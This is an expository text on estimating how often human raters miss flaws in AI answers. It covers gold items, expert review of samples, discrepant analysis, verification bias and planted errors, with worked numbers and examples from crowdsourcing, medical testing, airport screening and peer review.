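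| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other pairs, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

The hidden items separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. Each person judged only seven other pairs, so the 11-point gap amounts to less than one pair per person. Because those seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, the experiment can't show how well either kind of known-answer item predicts errors on difficult items.

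Raters can sometimes recognise gold items from clues that the makers overlooked. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports inviting back 26 raters who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. Based on the results, it recommends that a video file's metadata should not correspond to the expected answer. A new gold set without that weakness rejected 38.8% of submissions and changed the findings. One lightly compressed video format should look the same as the original, so its average rating should be zero. The average was −1.92 among raters who had passed the old gold set, −1.60 with no gold screening, and −0.09 among raters who had passed the new set. In this case, screening with the old set gave a worse result than no screening, probably because it kept the raters who were reading the metadata.

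Raters can also find gold items by comparing notes. For example, a project might show each ordinary item to three people but have only 100 gold items for 50 raters, each of whom sees 20 of them. A gold item then appears ten times on average, and any item that a group of raters has seen four times must be gold. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in and a shared server that exploit the limited size of gold sets in a similar way, and they report that the attack withstands several forms of randomisation. Raters who used it spent more time on the items it marked as gold but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of the work rose. Even so, their error rate on gold items was not a reliable estimate of their error rate on ordinary ones, because they treated the two differently.

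AI tools have weakened simple checks further, because a rater who pastes everything into a chatbot may well pass them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two language models passed an attention check that was meant to be easy to see, but only 24% of the crowdworkers did. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect free-text answers from crowds, and 44 of 100 had noticed responses written by a language model. Attention checks were among the common countermeasures. Gold items as hard as the ordinary ones would still measure the error rate of the verdicts the project receives, even if a chatbot produced those verdicts.

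A project can check whether raters recognize gold items by comparing the time they spend on gold and ordinary items, and by adding new gold items from time to time. If raters do much better on the old gold items than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

### Gold items with the wrong answer

When the known answer is wrong, the project records a mistake by every rater who gets the item right. If a fraction e of the supposedly flawed gold items are really sound, then

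apparent miss rate = (1 − e) × miss rate + e × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Klie and colleagues collect estimates that 5.8% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images, 6.1% in the test portion of a standard language dataset, and 23.9% in another. With e at 6%, A's miss rate would appear to be 34% instead of 30%. An excellent rater who misses 2% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers would appear to miss 8%. Wrong gold labels therefore distort estimates most for the best raters.

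How a project builds its gold set can also shift the result. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested a text classifier, not a person. The classifier scored 0.950 against labels that the researchers had adjudicated one-sidedly, 0.975 against a single annotator's labels, and 0.900 against a gold set built by a rule fixed before they saw the labels. They attribute the first figure to the selection rule. If only one of the three scores had been available, it could have been mistaken for the true score.

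The usual sign of a wrong gold label is that good raters agree on a different answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used AI models as the raters and looked for such cases in MMStar, a test of questions about images. On 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. The study treats these only as candidates for correction, because models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their answers were paired at random.

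Human experts can share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being sound (odds of 4 to 1), and each rater accepts 90% of sound answers and 30% of flawed ones. One acceptance triples the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. A second, independent acceptance raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%, but if the second rater makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the odds stay at 12 to 1. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats such judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label, for example when all the judges favour the longer of two responses. They also find that asking someone for a fresh label can sometimes settle the matter when asking more people to confirm the existing one can't.

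### Raters who expect a test

Raters may behave differently when they think somebody is checking. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that pathologists reading a test set may change their opinion to what they think is the "right" response, and that their results may not match their ordinary practice. It describes hiding test cases among a pathologist's real ones as preferable, but impractical with many pathologists in different regions.

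Some projects tell raters which items are tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tested openly marked gold questions on tasks such as outlining objects in images. Testing raters both at the start and regularly afterwards kept up the quality of their work significantly better than doing only one of these, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. However, a project that measures error only during visible tests will underestimate the error rate between them.

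Payment makes this worse, because raters who want a bonus have a reason to do just enough to get it. Liu and colleagues model a company that pays a bonus to raters whose results on gold items pass a threshold. If raters didn't react to the rule, the chance of misjudging one who is comfortably above the threshold would fall exponentially as the company added gold items. But raters who do react reduce their effort until they are close to the threshold. The randomness in who gets the bonus then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 25 to 100 items cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. The model assumes that raters calculate their effort quite precisely, which few people probably do, but it explains why a group's gold scores might cluster just above the threshold.

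The problem is smaller when gold items are permanent and well hidden. If raters know that some items are gold but can't tell which, they have reason to take the same extra care with all of them, so the estimate is right for as long as the checks continue.

### Removing raters and estimating their error

Many projects use gold items only to remove careless raters. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three items that told participants which label to select into every bundle of 30 posts, and dropped a participant's labels for that bundle if they failed two of the three. Such easy items suit this purpose because a careful person should never fail them. The filter is reasonable but quite loose. A participant who ignored 30% of the posts, and failed a check whenever they did, would still pass 78% of the time. Three items per bundle are also far too few to estimate anybody's error rate.

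Strict filters, by contrast, can remove accurate raters. If a project blocked raters after a single wrong gold answer, a rater who is right on 98% of gold items would have a one-in-three chance of being blocked within 20 items. Confidence intervals help here as well. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, developed them for each rater's error rate and used them to decide whom to remove. For example, if the limit were a 40% miss rate, a rater who had missed five of ten flawed items would have an interval from 24% to 76%. Because that range includes the limit, the project would have reason to collect more gold verdicts before deciding.

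Filtering causes a subtler problem when the project reuses the same gold verdicts to report the remaining raters' accuracy, because the reported figure will tend to be too high. Suppose 100 raters each see ten flawed gold items. Half have a true miss rate of 20% and half have 40%, for an average of 30%. If the project removes everyone who missed four or more, it will on average remove 31 of the weaker raters and 6 of the better ones, leaving 63.

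| | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 raters, true average | 30% |
| The 63 who remain, true average | 26% |
| The 63 who remain, measured on the gold items used to remove people | 19% |

The filter improved the group by four points, but the apparent improvement on the gold items is eleven. The other seven points come from luck, because the filter kept some raters who happened to do well on those ten items and removed some who happened to do badly. If all 100 raters were equally good and missed 30%, the same rule would remove 35 of them for no benefit, and the miss rate on the gold items would still fall to 21%. The 97% figure for attention checks in *Play Favorites* has this bias, because the project had already replaced the work of people who repeatedly failed them.

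The remedy is to keep a separate set of gold items that isn't used to decide which raters to remove. The study of video ratings used one new gold set to clean the data and a hidden one to measure accuracy afterwards, and the remaining participants passed the hidden items 97.5% of the time. A project with few gold items can split them in half, though each half will then give a wider interval. The 97.5% describes only the people who stayed, so estimating the reliability of earlier, unfiltered data requires the gold results of everyone who worked on them.

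## Having experts check a sample of judgments

A project has to know the answer to a gold item before raters see it. Alternatively, raters can judge ordinary items first, and someone with more time or knowledge can then check some of their judgments. Raters can't recognise the test items because nobody has chosen them yet. If the project chooses them at random, they are also as hard on average as the rest of the work, but it may be tempted to choose the items that raters disagreed about instead.

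### Who checks, and what they know

An expert who checks raters' judgments needs some advantage over them. More information is usually a better advantage than seniority, because a senior person with only the same evidence may miss the same flaws. If the raters judged a chatbot's answer, for example, the expert might run its code or open the papers it cites, which a hurried rater is unlikely to do.

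The project also has to decide whether the expert sees the raters' verdicts. People who see somebody else's answer first may drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In blind adjudication, the expert judges the item without seeing the verdicts. For medical tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that if experts have to construct a reference standard, they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

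Even when the verdicts are hidden, an expert who receives only disputed items knows that somebody found a problem with each one, so it helps to mix in undisputed items. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, took a similar precaution when they compared two laboratory tests for respiratory infections. They mixed 20 known negative samples into a set of stored samples they had chosen for their past results, so the laboratories couldn't assume that every sample was infected.

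An expert who judges without seeing the raters' verdicts may overlook a real flaw that a rater noticed. One compromise is to have the expert record a verdict before reading the raters' verdicts and reasons, and a second one afterward. The number of changed verdicts shows how much the raters influenced the expert, but not whether the changes were improvements.

A project with several experts can have two judge each item and call in a third only when they differ. This gives the same labels as a majority vote of three, because two matching verdicts already decide the vote. If each expert is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, and the third expert judges only 18% of the items. The gain in accuracy is smaller if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

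### Settling only the disagreements

In the base case of the running example, raters A and B disagree on 204 of the 1,000 answers. Suppose a perfect expert settles those and the project assumes that the other 796 verdicts are right. Of the 132 answers that only A flagged, 76 turn out to be sound. Of the 72 that only B flagged, 36 turn out to be flawed, so A was wrong to accept them. A therefore appears to be wrong on 112 answers, or 11.2%, when the true figure is 140, or 14%. B appears to be wrong on 9.2% instead of 12%.

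Both figures are 2.8 points too low because A and B were both wrong on 28 answers: 24 flaws that both accepted and 4 sound answers that both flagged. The expert never saw any of these. The shortfall is larger if the raters tend to miss the same flaws:

| | Expert settles disagreements, base case | Expert settles disagreements, shared-miss case | Truth in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's verdicts that are wrong | 11.2% | 8.6% | 14% |
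| B's verdicts that are wrong | 9.2% | 6.6% | 12% |
| A's miss rate | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| B's miss rate | 31% | 19% | 40% |
| Flawed share | 18% | 15% | 20% |

A and B look more accurate in the shared-miss case only because they share more of their mistakes. This distorts the estimated miss rates most. A misses 60 flaws, but the expert sees only 10 of them in this case. A larger project would not help, because the estimates would be the same with 10,000 answers.

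Settling the disagreements is enough to find out which of two raters did better on a batch, and by how many answers. The hidden mistakes count equally against both raters, so B is two points more accurate than A in every column.

### Adding a sample of the agreed answers

The remedy is for the expert to judge a random sample of the agreed answers as well. Suppose the expert checks 100 of the 796. On average 3.5 of these will be wrong. Say the expert finds four, of which three are flawed answers that both raters accepted and one is a sound answer that both flagged. Each sampled answer stands for 7.96 agreed answers, so

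A's error rate = (112 + 4 × 7.96) / 1,000 = 14.4%

B's error rate = (92 + 4 × 7.96) / 1,000 = 12.4%

The same weights give the miss rates. The three flaws represent about 24 that both raters missed, which brings A's misses to 36 + 24 = 60. The estimated number of flawed answers is 196, which includes 92 among the disagreements, 80 that both raters flagged, and the 24 that both missed. A's estimated miss rate is therefore 60 / 196, or 31%, close to the true 30%.

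These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only four mistakes. The 95% interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%, or 12 to 78 of the 796 answers. A's error rate could therefore be from 12.4% to 19.0%, and B's from 10.4% to 17.0%. A's miss rate could be from about 25% to 43%, even if we ignore the uncertainty about the answers that both raters flagged. The overlap between A's and B's error-rate intervals doesn't cast doubt on which rater is better, because shared mistakes add equally to both rates.

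If the expert checked only 20 agreed answers, they would have about an even chance of finding no mistakes, and the project might conclude that agreement is reliable. Even if the expert checked 100 and found none, the interval would extend to 3.7%, or 29 answers, slightly more than the true number of mistakes.

The project could instead have the expert check 304 answers drawn at random from all 1,000, which is the same amount of work. The margin of error on A's error rate would be slightly wider, roughly 3.3 points instead of 2.7. The margin on the difference between A's and B's error rates would be about 4 points, whereas settling every disagreement gives that difference exactly.

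The sample doesn't have to give every agreed answer the same chance of selection. If a project suspects that shared misses are more common in long answers, it could check half of the long ones and a twentieth of the short ones. Each mistake found in a long answer would then count as 2 and each mistake found in a short one as 20. These weights correct for the unequal chances as long as the project knows each answer's chance of selection and none is zero, as it is for every agreed answer when experts settle only the disagreements.

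### Discrepant analysis and verification bias

The discrepancy analysis mentioned earlier settles only the disagreements. Medical researchers also call it discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They use a third test to decide the cases where a new test and an established one differ, then revise their results to match the third test.

The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. The new test and the established one agree on 211, but both are wrong on 7 of these. They disagree on the other 9, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on 8 of them. If the researchers use the third test to revise only those 9 results, the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 cases of the disease (98%), when it actually found 44 of 51 (86%).

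The revision also can't lower the new test's apparent performance, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would improve apparent performance. In the running example, A and B agree on 79.6% of answers. If a coin flip settled each disagreement, A would match the revised labels on about 90%, even though the flips provide no information about A.

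The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by running a third test only on the cases where the first two disagree, even if the third test is perfect. It says an unbiased estimate requires the third test to be a reference standard and to cover at least some of the agreed cases. In the versions that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe, the third test is imperfect and doesn't meet the first requirement, so retesting some agreed cases may not be enough.

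Laboratories still revise results in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after an investigation of 62 discrepancies, 34 of which could not be resolved. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* used a two-out-of-three vote as its reference for four viruses, with the third test run only on samples where the first two disagreed. The new test's result was one of the votes, so a mistake it shared with the established test counted as correct.

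Tai and colleagues compared a new system with an established one and found that they disagreed on 86 results. An independent laboratory retested the disputed samples with a third test, without knowing the original outcomes. The third test matched the new system 55 times and the established one 31 times. Tai and colleagues reported these numbers but did not reclassify any results or change their agreement figures, because only the disputed samples had been retested and they did not regard the third test as a reference standard.

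Reclassifying the disputed results would have raised the new system's detection rate for rhinovirus and its close relatives from 91.5% to 98%. The new system detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established one reported. The third test contradicted the established system on 13 of the 16 apparent misses and confirmed 2 of the 5 detections that only the new system had made, so the revised count would have been 174 out of 177. The manufacturer of the new system paid for the study, so it had an interest in the higher figure.

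Verification bias, a broader problem, arises when researchers check only some cases against the reference, the choice of cases depends on the verdicts, and the calculation ignores this. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, studied it in cancer screening. Doctors can do a biopsy only when a screening test finds something suspicious. They follow the other participants for a time and assume those with no diagnosis are healthy. Ringham and colleagues model a test that finds 86% of cancers, in a trial where a tenth of participants have a procedure that reveals their true condition, such as preventive surgery. By their formula, the test appears to find about 98% of cancers.

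An AI developer would make the same mistake by having experts review only the answers that raters flag. Experts would check A's 220 flags and find 80 false alarms but no misses. If users later reported a tenth of the 60 flaws A missed, A would appear to miss 6 of 146 flaws, or 4%.

In the shared-miss case, A and B both overlook 50 of 200 flaws (25%), and real tests can miss cases together at a similar rate. Ringham and colleagues cite a screening trial in which both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers (24%). The usual year of follow-up didn't reveal these cancers either, and the investigators learned of them only because they had planned an extra period of follow-up.

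### How recent audits chose their items

People who audit datasets face the same choice, with the existing label treated as one rater's judgment. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long documents. Zhang started with questions that one AI system had answered confidently but scored zero on, also reviewed all 208 questions whose official answer was "Not answerable", and made 106 corrections. For example, one official answer gave the change in a company's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen, so the answer should have been −60.3%.

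Zhang's method is efficient because wrong labels are common among the questions that a capable system appears to fail. But when it starts from a system's failures, corrections can raise that system's score and can't lower it, as in discrepant analysis. The method could also easily miss a wrong label that matches the system's wrong answer. Zhang calls the questions a biased slice and says that the error rate of the whole benchmark "remains unmeasured" and that a random audit would establish it. Dividing 106 by 1,082 gives 9.8%, but this is not an estimate of that rate. Some corrections only clarify an ambiguous question, and a capable system also disputes the answers to about 95 questions that Zhang could not prove wrong.

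*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of every label, instead of a sample, in a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. Seven volunteer undergraduates spent about two years deciding whether each document fitted its label. The project lead then reviewed every "no" and "unsure" verdict and a sample of the "yes" verdicts. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, or 11.5% counting unresolved cases as errors. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

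This resembles the remedy for the running example, where the lead checked all the disputes and some of the agreements. But the lead sampled the "yes" verdicts to correct mistakes and improve the criteria, so the 10.5% does not account for errors in the "yes" verdicts that nobody rechecked.

In 2023, Larson, Leach and their colleagues had checked 1,000 training documents from each category and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, excluding documents that fit several categories. The full review found 9.0% for the same part of the dataset. Sampling error was about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline documents and notice patterns that are hard to see in a sample. For example, press releases turned up under both "news article" and "presentation", and reviewers had to read many documents to see that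 they were more common under "presentation". The reviewers also revised their criteria during the review, which may account for some of the difference. Random sampling prevents a biased choice of items, but the estimate can still be wrong if the reviewer hasn't yet learned what to look for.

Software can look for suspicious labels without experts, typically by training a model on the dataset and flagging the labels that differ from its predictions. Larson and Leach explain that this works when errors are rare, but the errors in this dataset were frequent and systematic, so a model trained on it learned them and gave high confidence to the wrong labels.

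*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools, each labeled safe or unsafe. The unsafe records also have labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm. Two of five reviewers independently checked every record and its labels, and a third decided when the two disagreed. The reviewers changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 changes to the detailed ones. Double review is more thorough than a single check, but the third reviewer saw only disputes, so any wrong label that the first two both accepted stayed in the benchmark.

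### When the expert is wrong

The calculations so far assumed a perfect expert. Suppose instead that the expert misses 10% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, independently of A and B. If this expert checked all 1,000 answers, A would appear to be wrong on 16.1% instead of 14%, because many of the expert's mistakes would count as A's. The effect is strongest on the 796 answers A and B agree on, where the expert would dispute about 48 although both raters are wrong on only 28. If the expert checks only 100 of these answers, each one represents about eight, so wrongly disputing one adds about eight mistakes to each rater's estimated total.

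A project might want a second opinion whenever the expert overturns a verdict that the raters agreed on. Rechecking only those cases can remove the expert's false alarms but won't reveal flaws the expert missed, so the project should also recheck some of the agreed verdicts that the expert upheld.

Expert mistakes that are independent of the raters' can make raters look worse than they are, but experts who share the raters' blind spots can make them look better. In the shared-miss case, A and B miss the same 50 flaws. If the expert also misses 30 of these and makes no other mistakes, A appears to be wrong on only 11% of answers, even if the expert checks every one.

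Anchoring also makes raters look better. If an expert who sees A's verdicts goes along with a quarter of A's mistakes, A's error rate appears to be 10.5%. The audit by Li and colleagues may have had this problem, because the reviewers were judging existing labels. They changed 67 of the 497 labels (13%) for how the agent failed. Three other people with similar training then labelled 50 of the unsafe records independently, and their choices matched the final label only 67.3% of the time. The reviewers might have disputed many more labels if they had started from scratch. However, Li and colleagues attribute the low match to some of the 14 categories being close in meaning, and the new annotators may also have made mistakes. To separate anchoring from these explanations, one group could label the same records with the existing labels visible and another group without them.

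Repeated review can still miss a mistake. In the benchmark that Zhang corrected, one question asked for two more companies from a set of slides. Reviewers treated the answer as "none" through two rounds, until an automatic check found one company that qualified.

To measure expert error, a project can have a second panel judge a random sample of the first panel's items without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the two panels differ on 8 of 100 answers. If every answer is either flawed or sound, one panel is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates average at least 4%. The true average is higher if both panels are also wrong on some of the answers they agree on. The panels are less likely to miss the same things if the second has different training or can use different evidence, for example by running the code.

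The project should not send only the 8 disputes to a third panel and treat the other 92 answers as correct, because that would be discrepant analysis again, this time of the experts. Where objective checks exist, it can give the experts gold items too, such as programs with thorough test suites, and measure their miss and false-alarm rates directly. An expert's record on programs may not predict how well they judge a legal argument or a medical summary, and for such items the second panel may be the best available check.

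## Planting errors of known type

An expert who checks raters' work can miss the same errors as the raters. If the people running a project plant errors in sound items, they know where each one is. They can also plant as many as they want, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes. The results apply to ordinary work only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

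### How to plant errors

1. Have experts examine a random sample of ordinary items, sort the natural errors they find into types, and record how common each type is.
2. Take items that experts have confirmed as sound, copy each one, and put a single error of a known type into the copy.
3. Ask someone who didn't write the error to confirm that it is a real error, that a rater could find it with the time and information available, and that the edit left no other trace.
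4. Mix the altered and untouched copies into the ordinary work at random, without telling raters which are which. Never give one rater both versions of an item.
5. Score each rater separately for each type of error.
6. Remove the altered copies, and every verdict on them, before anyone uses the labels.

Limiting each item to one error makes the verdicts interpretable. If a copy contained three errors and a rater had an independent 30% chance of missing each one, the rater would still flag the copy 97% of the time, and the flag wouldn't show which error prompted it.

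The edit also has to be consistent with the rest of the item. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) planted errors to test an automatic checker rather than human raters. The checker examines answers that a language model produces by querying a database. After planting an error in a query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results. Otherwise, the text would have contradicted the data, and the checker might have caught a contradiction that natural errors don't produce.

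Some planted errors are impossible to find. If someone changes a figure in a report and the report contains nothing to compare it with, even a careful reader will accept it. If 15% of the planted errors were like this, a rater who misses 30% of the findable ones would appear to miss about 40%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, notes that studies of inserted errors rarely check for this problem. Alharbi's own study tested AI models that review scientific papers on 145 errors in 55 manuscripts, and kept the contradicting evidence in place. In one example, the altered text gave a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gave 2.25.

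Alharbi counted an error as detected only if the review identified both its location and its nature. A project that collects only accept-or-flag verdicts can't be as strict, because a rater may flag an altered copy for an unrelated reason. If rater A notices 60% of planted errors and flags 10% of the remaining copies for other reasons, A flags 64% of the altered copies. The measured miss rate is then 36%, although A overlooked 40% of the planted errors. The untouched copies show how often A flags items for other reasons.

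A project needs to remove the altered copies from its training data. If it planted 50 errors and rater A missed 15 of them, leaving the copies in would add 15 wrong answers marked as good. If the project also needs a label for the original item, it can show the unaltered version to another rater.

### From types to a miss rate

A project usually plants similar numbers of each type so that it can measure each one. As with gold items of different difficulty, it then has to weight the results by how common each type is among natural errors:

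expected miss rate = sum over types of (share of natural errors × miss rate on planted errors of that type)

Suppose the 200 natural flaws in the running example fall into four types, and the project plants 50 errors of each type in rater A's work:

| Type of error | Share of natural flaws | Planted | Missed by A | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 40% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% |
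| Unsupported claim | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 9% |
| Faulty step in reasoning | 20% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10% |
| Necessary step left out | 10% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 7% |
| All | 100% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 30% |

A missed 40% of the planted errors, but the weighted figure is 30%, because the types that A misses most are the least common.

The shares in the second column have to come from a careful check of a random sample. If the project took them from the 140 flaws that A caught in ordinary work, wrong figures would make up 51% and omitted steps only 4%, because A catches most wrong figures and few omitted steps. The weighted miss rate would then be 24%. Experts who check the sample can introduce a smaller bias of the same kind, because they also overlook some types of flaw more than others.

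Weighting corrects for a different mix of error types, but not for planted errors being easier or harder to catch than natural errors of the same type. If A misses 70% of natural reasoning errors but only 50% of the planted ones, A's true overall miss rate is 34%, while the weighted estimate is still 30%.

### Peer reviewers and inserted flaws

Medical journals have used planted errors to test peer reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. They did worse on minor errors, reporting about one of the five on average, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

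The error that reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favoured one group. The errors they tended to miss included those concerning the context of the study. These results describe nine errors that the researchers chose, and we can't convert them into a miss rate for ordinary reviewing without knowing how common each kind is in submitted papers.

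The 70% figure may also overstate how much reviewers failed to notice. Houghton points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before identifying every error, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. Over 60% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

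The detection rate was even lower for natural errors. *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, a summary from Britain's NHS, cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Natural errors may be much harder to find than planted ones, but the two studies asked people to look for different things. The readers found about two discrepancies each, and the reviewers in the planted-error study reported about three major errors each. People may stop after finding a few problems, however many there are. The percentage found would then depend mostly on how many errors the document contains. Planting one error per item avoids this ambiguity.

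Raters may also look harder for errors in some items than in others. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that one reported a positive main finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version. If raters of AI answers are similarly lenient towards conclusions they like, planting errors only in answers whose conclusions they dislike would make the estimated miss rate too low.

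Planted errors are more reliable for comparing groups than for estimating a miss rate, because every group faces the same errors. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and found that training made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. A comparison of trained and untrained reviewers could still mislead if the training covered only the planted types of error.

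### Threats projected into baggage

Airports have planted errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the security screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system reveals whether it had added one. The screener then examines the bag again without the added image, so the real contents still get checked.

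Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many events a screener must see before the score is usable. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of measurement error)

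To estimate it, they randomly split each screener's events into two halves and calculated how closely the two sets of scores correlated. Reliability rises with the number of events according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many events has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula predicted the observed reliabilities well. They calculated the number of events required in each of eight half-year periods:

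| Reliability | Events per screener, average | Lowest and highest half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 |

They recommend about 100 events for a reliability of 0.7, if screeners detect fewer than 90% of the projected threats on average. That reliability is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but they advise at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

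The required number rose because the screeners' scores became more alike. Their average detection rate increased over the four years, which left less room for differences among them. The measurement error also shrank, but the real differences shrank faster. High reliability therefore means that a test distinguishes well between people, not that it measures anyone's miss rate accurately. If all of a project's raters missed exactly 30% of flaws, the reliability of their scores would be zero, even though the project could estimate that rate very precisely.

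These numbers would be hard to reach in AI evaluation. About 2.9% of the images at this airport contained a projected threat, so a screener had to examine about 4,300 images to see 125 of them. A rater who spends 50 minutes on each answer would need about 3,600 hours to review that many answers. A project with slow tasks would have to plant errors more often, pool the results of many raters, or accept less certainty about individuals.

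Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, collected ratings of projected images and found that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario. This was true of 8% of images with the threat inside a bag and 65% of those with it among loose items in a tray. A threat might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, float at an angle above a flat laptop, or have a pale halo around it. Images rated higher for artefacts and unrealistic scenarios tended to be easier, although the correlation with difficulty, as measured from the airport's reports, was weak (−0.17 to −0.29).

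Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. The projected threats therefore helped identify the better screeners but overestimated how often screeners detected real items.

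The covert tests also used planted items. These were real objects in real bags, so the tests were probably more realistic than projected images, but auditors chose the items and hid them according to the airport's protocol. The 79% also depends on how difficult the auditors made the tests, because the odds of detection in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The airport couldn't measure false alarms, because the system only counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for oversized liquids or badly packed electronics.

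### Comparing planted errors with natural ones

For OpenAI's 2024 study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had found it during a code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

The researchers tested whether the edits left obvious traces by training models to predict whether someone had altered a piece of code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. This doesn't show that the bugs looked natural, since a larger model may be better at finding bugs.

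Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. They did worse than the AI critics, and the researchers attributed most of the gap to the contractors writing shorter reviews, sometimes lacking specialist knowledge, and facing some bugs that were hard to spot. The reviews may have been shorter partly because the contractors stopped early, as peer reviewers tend to.

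OpenAI also had a set of natural bugs, which raters had pointed out in ordinary ChatGPT work. Contractors wrote complete reviews more often for these than for the inserted bugs, and the inserted bugs were more severe on average. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* acknowledges that much of the difference in difficulty arises because someone had already caught every natural bug.

The effect of this selection can be large. Take again the 120 obvious and 80 subtle flaws, of which A misses 10% and 60%. Suppose a second rater has the same miss rates for each kind, and consider how that rater would do on the flaws that A caught and on those that A missed:

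| Natural flaws | Obvious | Subtle | Second rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 (30%) |
| The 140 that A caught | 108 | 32 | 30 (21%) |
| The 60 that A missed | 12 | 48 | 30 (50%) |

Planted errors that exactly matched the natural ones would have a miss rate of 30%. A project that compared them with the flaws A had caught would wrongly conclude that the planted errors were too hard.

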